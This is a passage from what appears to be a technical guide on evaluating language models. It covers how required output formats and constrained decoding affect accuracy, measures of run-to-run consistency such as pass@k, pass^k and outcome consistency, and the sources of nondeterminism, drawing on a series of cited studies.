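Constrained decoding also doesn't always produce valid output. On schemas with 100 to 500 fields, Llama-3.2-1B's output matched the schema 13% of the time without constraints, and the best constrained-decoding program raised this only to 41%. Some programs reject outputs that the schema allows, which may include the right answer, while others let invalid outputs through. In a standard test suite with 45 categories, XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 and Guidance in one. These results date from early 2025, but running a validator on constrained output is still worthwhile because it takes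 almost no compute.

### Does asking for a format make answers worse?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested inexpensive models of the time with free text, format instructions and JSON mode. On the GSM8K maths problems, instructions to follow a JSON schema cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76.6% to 49.3%. On a puzzle that requires the last letters of several words, JSON mode cut it from 56.7% to 1.8%.

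GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the puzzle collapsed because the model put the answer field before the reasoning field in every JSON-mode response, so it answered before working anything out. Some other losses look like format failures. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K, but 60% of its JSON responses didn't parse, which could account for most of the drop. Parsing errors can't explain why Llama 3 8B fell from 70.1% to 28.0% on the letters puzzle, though, because its parsing error rate was only 0.15%.

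On classification tasks, requiring a format often helped. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 diseases, JSON mode raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors in choosing one.

According to Geng and colleagues, Will Kurt argued in a 2024 rebuttal that poor prompts and badly designed schemas caused the reported losses. They reused Kurt's prompts to test Llama-3.1-8B on three of the same reasoning tasks. The best constrained-decoding program improved accuracy by about 3 to 4 points on each, including from 80.1% to 83.8% on GSM8K. This comparison measures the effect of constrained decoding, not of requesting JSON, since the task called for JSON with or without it.

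Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, matched their prompts more carefully. They asked GPT-4o for its reasoning and then its answer in each of four formats: free text, JSON, XML and YAML. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each tested at two significance levels. The format had a significant effect in two of the 24 combinations at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two, and in three at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce two or three.

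This is good evidence that a two-field schema seldom does GPT-4o much harm, but it doesn't rule out moderate effects. One task had only 40 questions, and even an 8-point difference in favour of JSON wasn't significant there. On GSM8K, GPT-4o got about 95% right in every format, so the problems may have been too easy to show a loss of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also found that smaller models were more sensitive, with a causal effect in 7 of 24 scenarios, while the reasoning model o3 was consistently resilient.

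### The prompt or the mask

If a required format lowers accuracy, the cause could be the request in the prompt, which gives the model a second task, or the constrained-decoding mask, which changes its choice of tokens. Lee and colleagues published an experiment in April 2026 that separates the two. They tested ten models with four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested the format, then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the request, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the mask.

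For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, the prompt cost an average of 3.9 points of accuracy on the reasoning tasks, and the mask another 1.6. These models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The 3.9 points apply to the most detailed prompt, which included the grammar and examples. Averaged over all versions of the prompt, the results were:

| Condition | Valid outputs | Accuracy |
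|---|---|---|
| Free text | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Prompt requests the format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt requests it, constrained decoding enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Format compliance rose by more than 36 points, but accuracy did not rise. Consistent with this, statistical tests found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present with the prompt alone, and in the other 3 it appeared only with the mask.

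Constrained decoding can still be useful for an application that rejects invalid output. The accuracy figures count a right answer even if its format is broken, which suits a study of reasoning but not such an application. If right answers were equally common among valid and invalid responses, the share of responses that are both valid and correct would be about 0.557 × 0.573 = 32% without the mask and 0.922 × 0.557 = 51% with it. For such an application, the gain in valid output would easily outweigh the 1.6-point loss in accuracy.

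The size of the loss also depends on the grader. On the mathematics problems, the average loss was 10.1 points when a rule-based parser graded the answers, but 6.6 when a language model compared them for mathematical equivalence. About a third of the apparent loss therefore occurred because the parser failed to recognise right answers in an unfamiliar format.

Response length may help explain how requesting a format in the prompt can make a model worse at mathematics. In 71% of cases, the formatted response was shorter than the free-text one. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format had changed the response's length most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a format disrupts the working a model would otherwise write out.

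Three newer closed-weight models lost little or no accuracy without constrained decoding. Average accuracy on the reasoning tasks rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano, an older model, lost 5.2 points.

With constrained decoding in XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, but it did not fall on the same problems with constrained JSON. In XML, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which would pass a schema check. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model mainly on JSON.

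The effect of the mask may also depend on the model's training. *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, by Schall and de Melo, compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text. But it frequently harmed models further trained to follow instructions, at least on text-generation tasks.

### Long schemas and token limits

All the schemas in *The Format Tax* were short. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, June 2026) used a much longer one, which required the model to restate the problem, classify it, list the known values, describe a strategy, and explain and verify every step before giving the final answer. The whole prompt had 1,774 characters, compared with 82 for the free-text prompt.

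A long prompt could lower accuracy even without JSON. Fan therefore added a control, a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose under headings. The models answered 100 problems from the hardest level of a collection of competition mathematics, with these average accuracies:

| Model | Free text, short prompt | Prose, detailed prompt | JSON, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
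| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan's explanation is that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity. Sonnet had capacity to spare, so its correctness barely fell, while the two smaller models were near their limits.

Most of Haiku's fall in accuracy came from responses being cut off. The limit was 2,048 tokens per response, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit it. Fan reports no parsing failures, but when the grader couldn't read a response as JSON, it took the last number as the answer. A response that stopped halfway therefore counted as wrong, when it belonged in the "missing or cut off" class. Accuracy rose to 81.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and to 84.0% with 8,192, when only 2% of responses hit the limit. The last figure is above the 80.7% for detailed prose, so there is little sign that JSON itself reduced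 accuracy, though the two figures come from different limits.

Haiku was vulnerable because its answers are long. On problems that both models solved in free text, it used a median of 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet. A schema that requires several extra paragraphs is therefore much more likely to push Haiku over the limit.

GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's explanation. None of the model's responses hit the limit, yet it scored 28 points lower with the long JSON schema than in free text. Quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. The prose control suggests that the more detailed instructions caused about 9 of the 28 points and the JSON about 19.

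Fan then varied the length of the schema. The shortest version asked for the answer alone, the next for reasoning and an answer, and the third for an approach, a list of steps and an answer:

| Model | Free text | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Steps and answer | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
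| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No model did appreciably worse than in free text when the schema included reasoning as well as an answer. JSON syntax alone therefore did not appreciably reduce correctness, at least for these models and tasks.

The evidence on stronger models is less firm. Sonnet scored 93% with the full schema in the original test, but 60% and 63% in two later checks. Fan attributes the fall to changes in the provider's systems, because the other Sonnet results stayed stable. But the condition that changed had the longest schema, so it is hard to rule out that the format itself reduced accuracy. On 133 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved 10 problems only in free text and 3 only in JSON. A McNemar test, which compares two such counts, gives a p-value of 0.092,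 so the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the studies disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5

Both 2026 studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics. One found a small gain from JSON, the other a loss of 36 points. Their conditions were very different:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Reasoning and answer | Full analysis with many nested fields |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
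| Problems | 500 of mixed difficulty | 100 of the hardest level |
| Accuracy in free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy when the prompt asks for JSON | 92.9% | 52.5% |

Problem difficulty probably matters least, since the two free-text scores are only 3 points apart. The schema and the token limit matter far more. When Fan used a schema with the same two fields, Haiku scored 90.3%, close to Lee and colleagues' result. When Fan kept the long schema but raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%.

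Neither result predicts how much a different schema would reduce another model's correctness, but a team can measure this on its own items by running the test three times: once in free text, once in prose with equally detailed instructions, and once with the schema the application will use. If correctness drops only with the schema and few responses hit the limit, the format is the likely cause. If it drops just as much in the prose run, the instructions are probably too long.

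Fan didn't test schema-based constrained decoding, so the study doesn't show whether it would have made the losses larger. Fan cites another 2026 study, by Ray, in which strictly enforcing a schema made every output of some small models valid but cut accuracy by up to 8.7 points.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Several of the worst results come from formats that leave the model no room to write out its working, such as GPT-4o's 17.0% accuracy with the answer-only schema. The other two models in that test did much better, possibly because they wrote out some working despite the instruction.

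Forced function calls can have the same effect. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of Fan's hard problems in free text, 51% in JSON mode and 10% when it had to reply with a function call. In that last case, it filled in the function's inputs without reasoning first and wrote a median of 328 tokens instead of 752. When the call was optional, it made one on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. Function calls needn't be harmful, though. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with them than with written format instructions on five of eight tasks.

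The simplest precaution is to put a reasoning field before the answer field and check that the model keeps to that order. A more thorough one is to let the model answer in free text, then ask it in a second call to convert the answer to the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single formatted response, and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. The two-call method also recovered part of the quality that most models had lost when writing in LaTeX.

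On average, the converted answers were about 2 points more accurate than the free-text ones. Changing only the format should not improve accuracy, so the model may sometimes have corrected an answer or supplied a missing one. The second call could also make a correct answer wrong, so a tester should compare the answers before and after conversion. It roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer. Some teams use it only to repair responses that failed to parse.

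Reasoning models can separate solving from formatting within one call, because they work through the problem before writing the formatted output. Turning on reasoning improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but reduced it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It didn't prevent the loss of writing quality. With extended thinking, Opus 4.7's accuracy on the AIME problems in JSON rose from 91.0% to 94.7%, though that difference could also be chance.

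In one version, Fan used a single prompt to ask the model to solve the problem in plain language and then write the result as JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to their free-text scores of 89.0% and 59.6%. Fan takes this as support for the idea that reasoning and formatting compete.

But the prompt also used a much shorter schema, which alone could explain Haiku's improvement. Haiku scored 86.0% with the short "steps and answer" schema even without a separate reasoning phase. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% in the same setup, so the separate phase probably did help the weaker model. A team with a long schema could therefore first remove the fields that no program reads, which adds no cost per request, and add a second call only if accuracy is still too low.

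### Format and variety

A required format can also change how varied the answers are. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared prose replies with replies in a data format, using questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a tree. Average surprisal, which is higher for rarer answers, fell from 1.80 bits in prose to 1.58 bits in the data format. On average, the models therefore moved towards the most common answers, although the change was significant in only 6 of the 44 individually. If the same happens across repeated runs of one model, adding a schema could make the runs agree more often without making them more correct. A test of run-to-run robustness should therefore use the application's output format.

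## Measuring agreement across repeated runs

To measure run-to-run robustness, a tester runs every item several times and records the class, parsed answer and raw text of each response. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a success. For a release decision, this is normally a response that is both valid and correct. Computing the same measures separately for format and content shows which of the two varies.

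### What each measure is for

Suppose a model answers the same request for a 40-dollar refund ten times. Eight replies give the amount as 40 and two give it as 400. The last column below gives the score for this one item, and the test result is the average of these scores over all items.

| Measure | Definition | Decision it serves | Refund item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | Share of runs that succeed | How many errors to expect over many requests | 0.8 |
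| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | Whether to pay for several attempts and keep a good one | 1.0 (k = 3) |
| pass^k | Chance that all k runs succeed | Whether to let the model repeat a task without review | 0.467 (k = 3) |
| Majority correctness | 1 if the most common answer is right, otherwise 0 | Whether to take a vote among runs | 1 |
| Total agreement of raw text | 1 if all runs return identical text, otherwise 0 | Whether software tests can compare outputs character by character | 0 |
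| Total agreement of parsed answers | 1 if all runs give the same answer, otherwise 0 | Whether customers with the same request will get the same treatment | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², where p is the success probability | Whether failures fall on the same items each time | 0.36 |

A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempts. Programmers can often check by running the code, but a refund system usually has no such check, and each customer sees only one attempt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k for this kind of work in *τ-bench* (2024), their test of customer-service agents. Anthropic likewise recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent.

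Majority correctness can differ a lot from mean success. If a model had a 60% chance of success on every item, its mean success would be 60%, but with enough runs the most common answer would be right on nearly all items. If the chance were 40% and each item had only one possible wrong answer, the most common answer would be wrong on nearly all items.

### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

Nobody knows an item's true success probability, so a tester has to estimate these measures from n runs, of which c succeeded. Yao and colleagues give the standard formulas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

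pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The formulas count groups of runs. Ten runs contain C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three. With eight successes, C(8, 3) = 56 of these groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120 = 0.467. Only two runs failed, so every group of three contains at least one success and the estimate of pass@3 is 1.0.

The measured 0.8 is only an estimate from ten runs, unlike Model B's probability, which is exact. The plug-in method treats this estimate as exact, giving 0.512 for pass^3 and 0.992 for pass@3. Those values are correct if the true probability is 0.8, but a tester who repeats the ten-run exercise many times will not measure exactly 0.8 each time. Across the repetitions, the plug-in values average 0.549 for pass^3 and 0.981 for pass@3. On average, then, the plug-in method overstates a model's dependability and understates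 what it can do with several attempts, while the counting formulas give the true values.

The formulas are correct only on average. The estimate of pass^3 is 0.292 for an item with seven successes in ten runs and 0.7 for one with nine, so the estimate for a single item is unreliable. The formulas also need at least k runs per item. With exactly k runs, pass^k is the share of items on which every run succeeded. Both methods assume that runs are independent, which is doubtful if a tester sends them all within a minute and the provider has a fault in that minute.

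### Averaging over items comes last

Pass^k should be computed for each item and then averaged. Anthropic's guide says that an agent with a 75% success rate per trial has a 0.75³ ≈ 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This is true of a single task, or of a test in which every task has the same success rate. But the guide points out that success rates differ by task, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. Cubing the 70% average of those two gives 0.343, whereas the correct pass^3 is (0.9³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 0.427.

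Raising the average to a power gives too low a figure unless all items are equally hard for the model. The same shortcut overestimates pass@k, giving 0.973 in this example instead of the correct 0.937.

On real tests the error can be enormous. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran three agents three times on OSWorld, the test of desktop computer tasks. The third column below shows the result of the shortcut:

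| Model | Mean success | Mean success cubed | Measured pass^3 | pass^3 / mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with the Agent S3 software) | 0.576 | 0.191 | 0.454 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.346 | 0.612 | 0.87 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.508 | 0.131 | 0.357 | 0.70 |

GPT-5 completed almost half of the tasks on all three runs, whereas cubing its average success rate would give fewer than one in five. Its successes were concentrated on tasks it could do nearly every time.

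The last column shows a measure from *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service test in Southeast Asian languages. It divides pass^3 by mean success, which gives the chance that, after one successful run on a randomly chosen task, two more runs on that task would also succeed. The ratio is useful for comparing models of different ability, but it ignores tasks the model never completes, so a model that always succeeds on one task in ten and always fails on the rest gets the maximum score of 1.

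### Figures for different k

pass^k falls as k rises, and pass@k rises, so a figure without its k is meaningless. Agent S3 with GPT-5 has a pass^1 of 58%, a pass^3 of 45% and a pass^10 of about 36%, all on the same benchmark. A supplier that quotes pass^3 will look better than a competitor that quotes pass^10, even if they sell the same agent.

A model's score at one value of k does not determine its score at another, because the drop as k increases depends on how success is spread over the items. Suppose one model has a 0.9 chance of success on every item, while another always succeeds on 70% of items and always fails on the rest. The first model leads by 0.729 to 0.7 at k = 3 but trails by 0.656 to 0.7 at k = 4. A team should therefore choose k to suit the application before seeing any results. If a customer typically makes five similar requests in a month and one failure would lose the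 customer, k = 5 is a sensible choice.

### Agreement regardless of correctness

Total agreement needs no answer key, which makes it cheap to measure. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, defined one version for the raw text and another for the parsed answer, so that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" disagree as text but agree as answers. They ran five models ten times each at temperature zero on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. These are the results for four of the models on 100 questions in college mathematics, in per cent:

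| Model | Median accuracy | Right in all ten runs | Right in at least one | Same answer in all ten | Identical text in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38 | 34 | 39 | 89 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 44 | 88 | 50 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.5 | 22 | 85 | 25 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.5 | 3 | 75 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the highest agreement. It gave the same answer every time on 89 questions, but 55 of those answers were wrong. GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer every time on only 6 questions. Ranking these models by agreement would put GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got about 38 questions right, above GPT-4o, which got about 69 right.

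GPT-4o did not produce the same text in all ten runs on any of these questions. Even on an easy task, working out the order of three objects, it gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions but identical text on only 36.8%. Differences in wording don't matter for most applications, but they do for programs that search the text for an exact phrase and for engineers whose automated tests compare today's output with yesterday's. Like pass^k, total agreement falls as the number of runs rises, so a report should state the number of runs.

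Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency, which depends only on whether each run succeeded. They run each task K times, estimate the success probability p as the share of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. In their example, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two under the same policy, so the task would score 0.04.

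Outcome consistency is a rescaled version of the chance that two runs on an item have the same outcome. That chance is p² + (1 − p)², which ranges from 0.5, when p is 0.5, to 1, when p is 0 or 1. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². An outcome consistency of 0.36 therefore means that two runs have the same outcome 68% of the time, and the percentage may be easier to explain to a manager.

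The measure is too high when there are few runs. A model that tossed a coin on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because small samples often split unevenly by chance. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable, just as pass^k scores at different values of k are not.

Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. The average of (2p − 1)² over tasks can't be lower than the same expression with the overall accuracy in place of p. An agent with 95% or 5% accuracy therefore scores at least 0.81, while at 50% accuracy the minimum is 0. Comparisons of outcome consistency are fairest between agents of similar accuracy.

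### How often outcomes change

In a study published in April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. Pass@10 was about 78% and pass^10 about 36%. The agent therefore failed about 22% of the tasks every time, completed about 36% every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 42%. According to Anthropic's guide, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by k = 10. This happens on a single task of medium difficulty, but a real test also includes tasks the agent always completes and tasks it never completes.

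The study also looked for ways to make agents more dependable. Many OSWorld instructions don't specify exactly what the checker will accept. Rewriting the instructions to make this explicit raised pass^3 from 0.454 to 0.576 for GPT-5 and from 0.612 to 0.673 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the apparent randomness therefore comes from the agent interpreting an ambiguous request differently each time. Removing the randomness itself, with temperature zero and fixed batch handling, raised pass^3 for two small open models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS, but lowered it from 0.222 to 0.166 for a small Qwen model.

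To compare two settings, the researchers used two tests that suit any repeated-run data. A McNemar test counts the tasks that changed from "succeeds every time" to "doesn't", and the reverse. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes per task, so it also registers a change from one success in three to two. For Kimi 2.5, clearer instructions significantly increased successes per task on the Wilcoxon test, but the McNemar test showed no significant increase in the number of tasks on which the model succeeded every time.

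*E-Bench* (2026), a test from July in which agents change data in real software products, has results for newer models. It ran each of 11 models three times per task and gave no partial credit:

| Model | Success in at least one run | Success in all three runs | Mixed results | Never successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 87.6% | 58.8% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 57.6% | 25.4% | 17.0% |

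Kimi-K3 had the highest mean success rate of all the models, at 73.8%. It leads GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points on pass@3 but by only 1.2 on pass^3, so most of its advantage is in tasks it completes in some runs but not all. Based on these figures, a buyer who needs a model to change live data reliably has little reason to prefer either.

With two runs per item, the share of items with mixed results is twice the difference between mean success and pass^2. On the travel tasks in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean success of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 75%, so it had mixed results on 25% of these tasks and failed none of them twice. The whole test had only 20 tasks, so one or two failures could account for the pattern. Gupta's claim that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20 to 40% goes beyond these figures.

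### Stable averages, changing items

A total score can stay almost the same while results on individual items change, as happened with Terra in the test on views of buildings. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested how well models prepare input for particle physics software. They ran ten models five times on each of 28 tasks, using one desktop workstation. They gave each response a score from 0 to 1 for partial correctness and a separate pass or fail based on critical details such as the beam energy.

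The mean score hardly moved between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.013. Yet 49 of the 280 model-task combinations (17.5%) passed in some runs and failed in others. These changes nearly cancelled out in the total, as one would expect. Each model had about five such tasks. If each were an independent coin toss, the number of passes would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, compared with a measured average of 0.94.

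One run per task gives a fair idea of a model's average, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone choosing between models. However, Singh and Vempati warn against ranking models that are only one or two passes apart. The study covers only locally run models, most of them small, so the 17.5% figure doesn't show how often results from commercial services such as GPT-5.5 or Claude would change between runs.

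Counting only passes and failures can also miss variation. Singh and Vempati ran another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, 100 times on a single request for simulation commands. All 100 responses failed, so its outcome consistency was a perfect 1. All had syntax or format errors, but by the researchers' main classification only 58 also had missing or wrong physics content. A developer who fixed only the syntax and format errors would therefore get usable commands from some runs and faulty ones from others.

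The pass counts also depended on the parser. On five tasks that required JSON, the ten models passed 198 of 250 repeated runs under an earlier version of the scoring rules, but only 101 of those runs would have passed with a strict parser.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues studied repeated runs of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times, at temperature zero where possible, on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling, and on the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench.

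The combined consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. Trajectory consistency compares how often an agent takes each type of action, and in what order, across runs. Resource consistency falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs. If the standard deviation of these quantities is, on average, half the mean, resource consistency is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

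Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Their use of tokens and computing time varied widely, especially on GAIA, so budgeting is hard even when the answers are right. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily with task difficulty. The researchers had thought it might be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents nearly always succeed on easy tasks and fail on very hard ones.

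Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a combined consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. The consistency scores also measure how much the order of actions and the cost vary between runs, so they don't mean that the agent repeats its result 61% or 84% of the time.

Perhaps the most surprising finding is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be right, but low accuracy could also explain small models' high outcome consistency. A model that fails nearly every task scores as high on this measure as one that nearly always succeeds. An agent with 10% accuracy can't score below 0.64, while one with 60% can score as low as 0.04. Comparing pass^5 as well would show whether a small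 model was consistently succeeding or consistently failing.

The researchers concede that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they used only one set of supporting software for each. Other software could give quite different results. They also note that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be in practice, if the best accuracy requires a higher temperature. An early preprint of the study contained a mistake in calculating outcome consistency, which the version published at ICML 2026 corrects, so it is worth checking which version a quoted figure comes from.

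### The same wrong answer every time

Teams without an answer key can sometimes measure only consistency, and may be tempted to treat it as a sign of correctness. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested in March whether consistency indicates correctness, using a task with a known answer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received a table of statistics on how active various genes were under two conditions. They had to select genes by rules such as "false discovery rate of at most 0.05", which a spreadsheet could apply by filtering one column. Each model ran ten times per prompt.

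Riasat compared lists of genes using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one list. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common.

| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, against the right list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Relaxed threshold, against the right list | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
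| Top 20 borderline genes, against the right list | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes, between runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the borderline task, each of the three models gave the same list in all ten runs, but only Gemini's list was correct. For two lists of 20 genes, GPT-5.2's index of 0.14 means that its list shared about five genes with the correct one. It therefore made the same fifteen or so mistakes in every run, and comparing the runs with each other would not have revealed them.

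In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. They looked like real gene names and recurred from run to run. A format check would have accepted them, but a simple check against the names in the input would have rejected them all.

Claude's zeros are so uniform that a fault in the setup is a real possibility. For instance, the table may never have reached the model. An index of 0 can also come from an empty list, and a model that returns an empty list in all ten runs counts as perfectly stable. The study used one dataset, so it can't show how common stable errors are. The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini do show that they occur, since both models handled the strict threshold perfectly but failed consistently on the relaxed one.

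### Repeated prompts and reworded prompts

Riasat's study also includes a model that was stable when a prompt was repeated but not when it was reworded. Two prompts asked for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same set. Each prompt produced highly stable lists when repeated, but Gemini's lists for the two prompts had a Jaccard index of only 0.08, or about three genes in common. The prompts differed in more than wording, though, because one put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on effect size.

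Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (July 2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care to preserve meaning when rewording questions. They used GPT-4.1 mini to reword questions from four tests of facts and mathematics, and discarded versions that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. They then gave the questions to 13 models with settings meant to remove randomness.

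Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but many individual results changed. On the factual test SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across all the wordings. But these two methods gave different grades on 13.9% of questions, and 29.7% of questions received at least two different grades across the wordings. The highest values of these figures across all models and tests were 23% and 47%. On the factual tests, "not attempted" was a separate grade, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

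Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in every wording. These figures resemble pass@k and pass^k, but they show how much the answer depends on the wording, whereas repeated runs show how much chance affects the answer to one wording. The number of wordings also differs between questions, so the figures don't correspond to any single k.

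Some of the measured instability may come from errors in the rewording. On the GSM8K maths problems, average accuracy over the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points below the original for every model, weak or strong. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98% of the pairs they examined. If one reworded problem in twenty had a different answer from the original, even a perfect model would lose about 5 points. The majority vote, which a few bad versions can't easily change, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

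The study also has no repeated runs of the same wording, and commercial models can vary even at temperature zero. Its results therefore don't show how much of the disagreement in GPT-4.1's answers comes from changes in wording and how much would have appeared with identical prompts.

A tester can separate sensitivity to phrasing from chance variation by running each of five wordings five times. If the answers agree within each wording but differ between wordings, the model is sensitive to phrasing, which repeating a single prompt would not have revealed. If runs of the same wording disagree as much as runs of different wordings, the phrasing has little effect and the variation is due to chance.

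## Why the same prompt gives different answers

The same prompt can produce different results because of the model, the computers that run it, the tools it uses or the test itself. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, sorts the sources of variation by where they enter the system and suggests a way to control or replay each. The table below adapts this scheme and adds the grader.

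| Source | What changes between runs | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draw of each token | Fix the random seed or set the temperature to zero, and see whether the spread shrinks |
| Shared batches | Rounding in the model's arithmetic | On hardware the team controls, send requests one at a time, then again under load |
| Provider changes | The model or software behind an unchanged name | Repeat a fixed set of items on later dates |
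| Tools and environment | Search results, database records, the clock | Record the tools' replies once and replay them in every run |
| Grader | The score for an unchanged response | Grade the same stored responses several times |

Checking the grader first makes sense because it requires no new model runs. If the grades are stable and the tools' replies are held fixed, any remaining variation at temperature zero probably comes from the server. Provider changes tend to shift results from a certain date onwards, while batch effects come and go within minutes.

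A seed is a number that sets the starting point of a random number generator, so the same seed produces the same series of draws. It controls sampling only if every run uses the draws in the same order. A seed also can't keep a database record or a web page from changing. Hydari and Iqbal note that commercial services which accept a seed may promise only a best effort.

With agents, a small difference in sampling can lead to a different action. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service agent has a 64% probability of looking up the order first, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of denying the request. About one run in five therefore starts with an escalation, and everything the agent receives afterwards is different. These differences also limit the replay test, because a run that takes a new action may need a record that nobody saved.

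### How other people's requests change an answer

Batch effects are the least obvious source of variation. They start with the way computers round numbers. Most of a model's arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and drop the rest. Every addition may involve rounding, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, gives this example, in which 10²⁰ is a one followed by 20 zeros:

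(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

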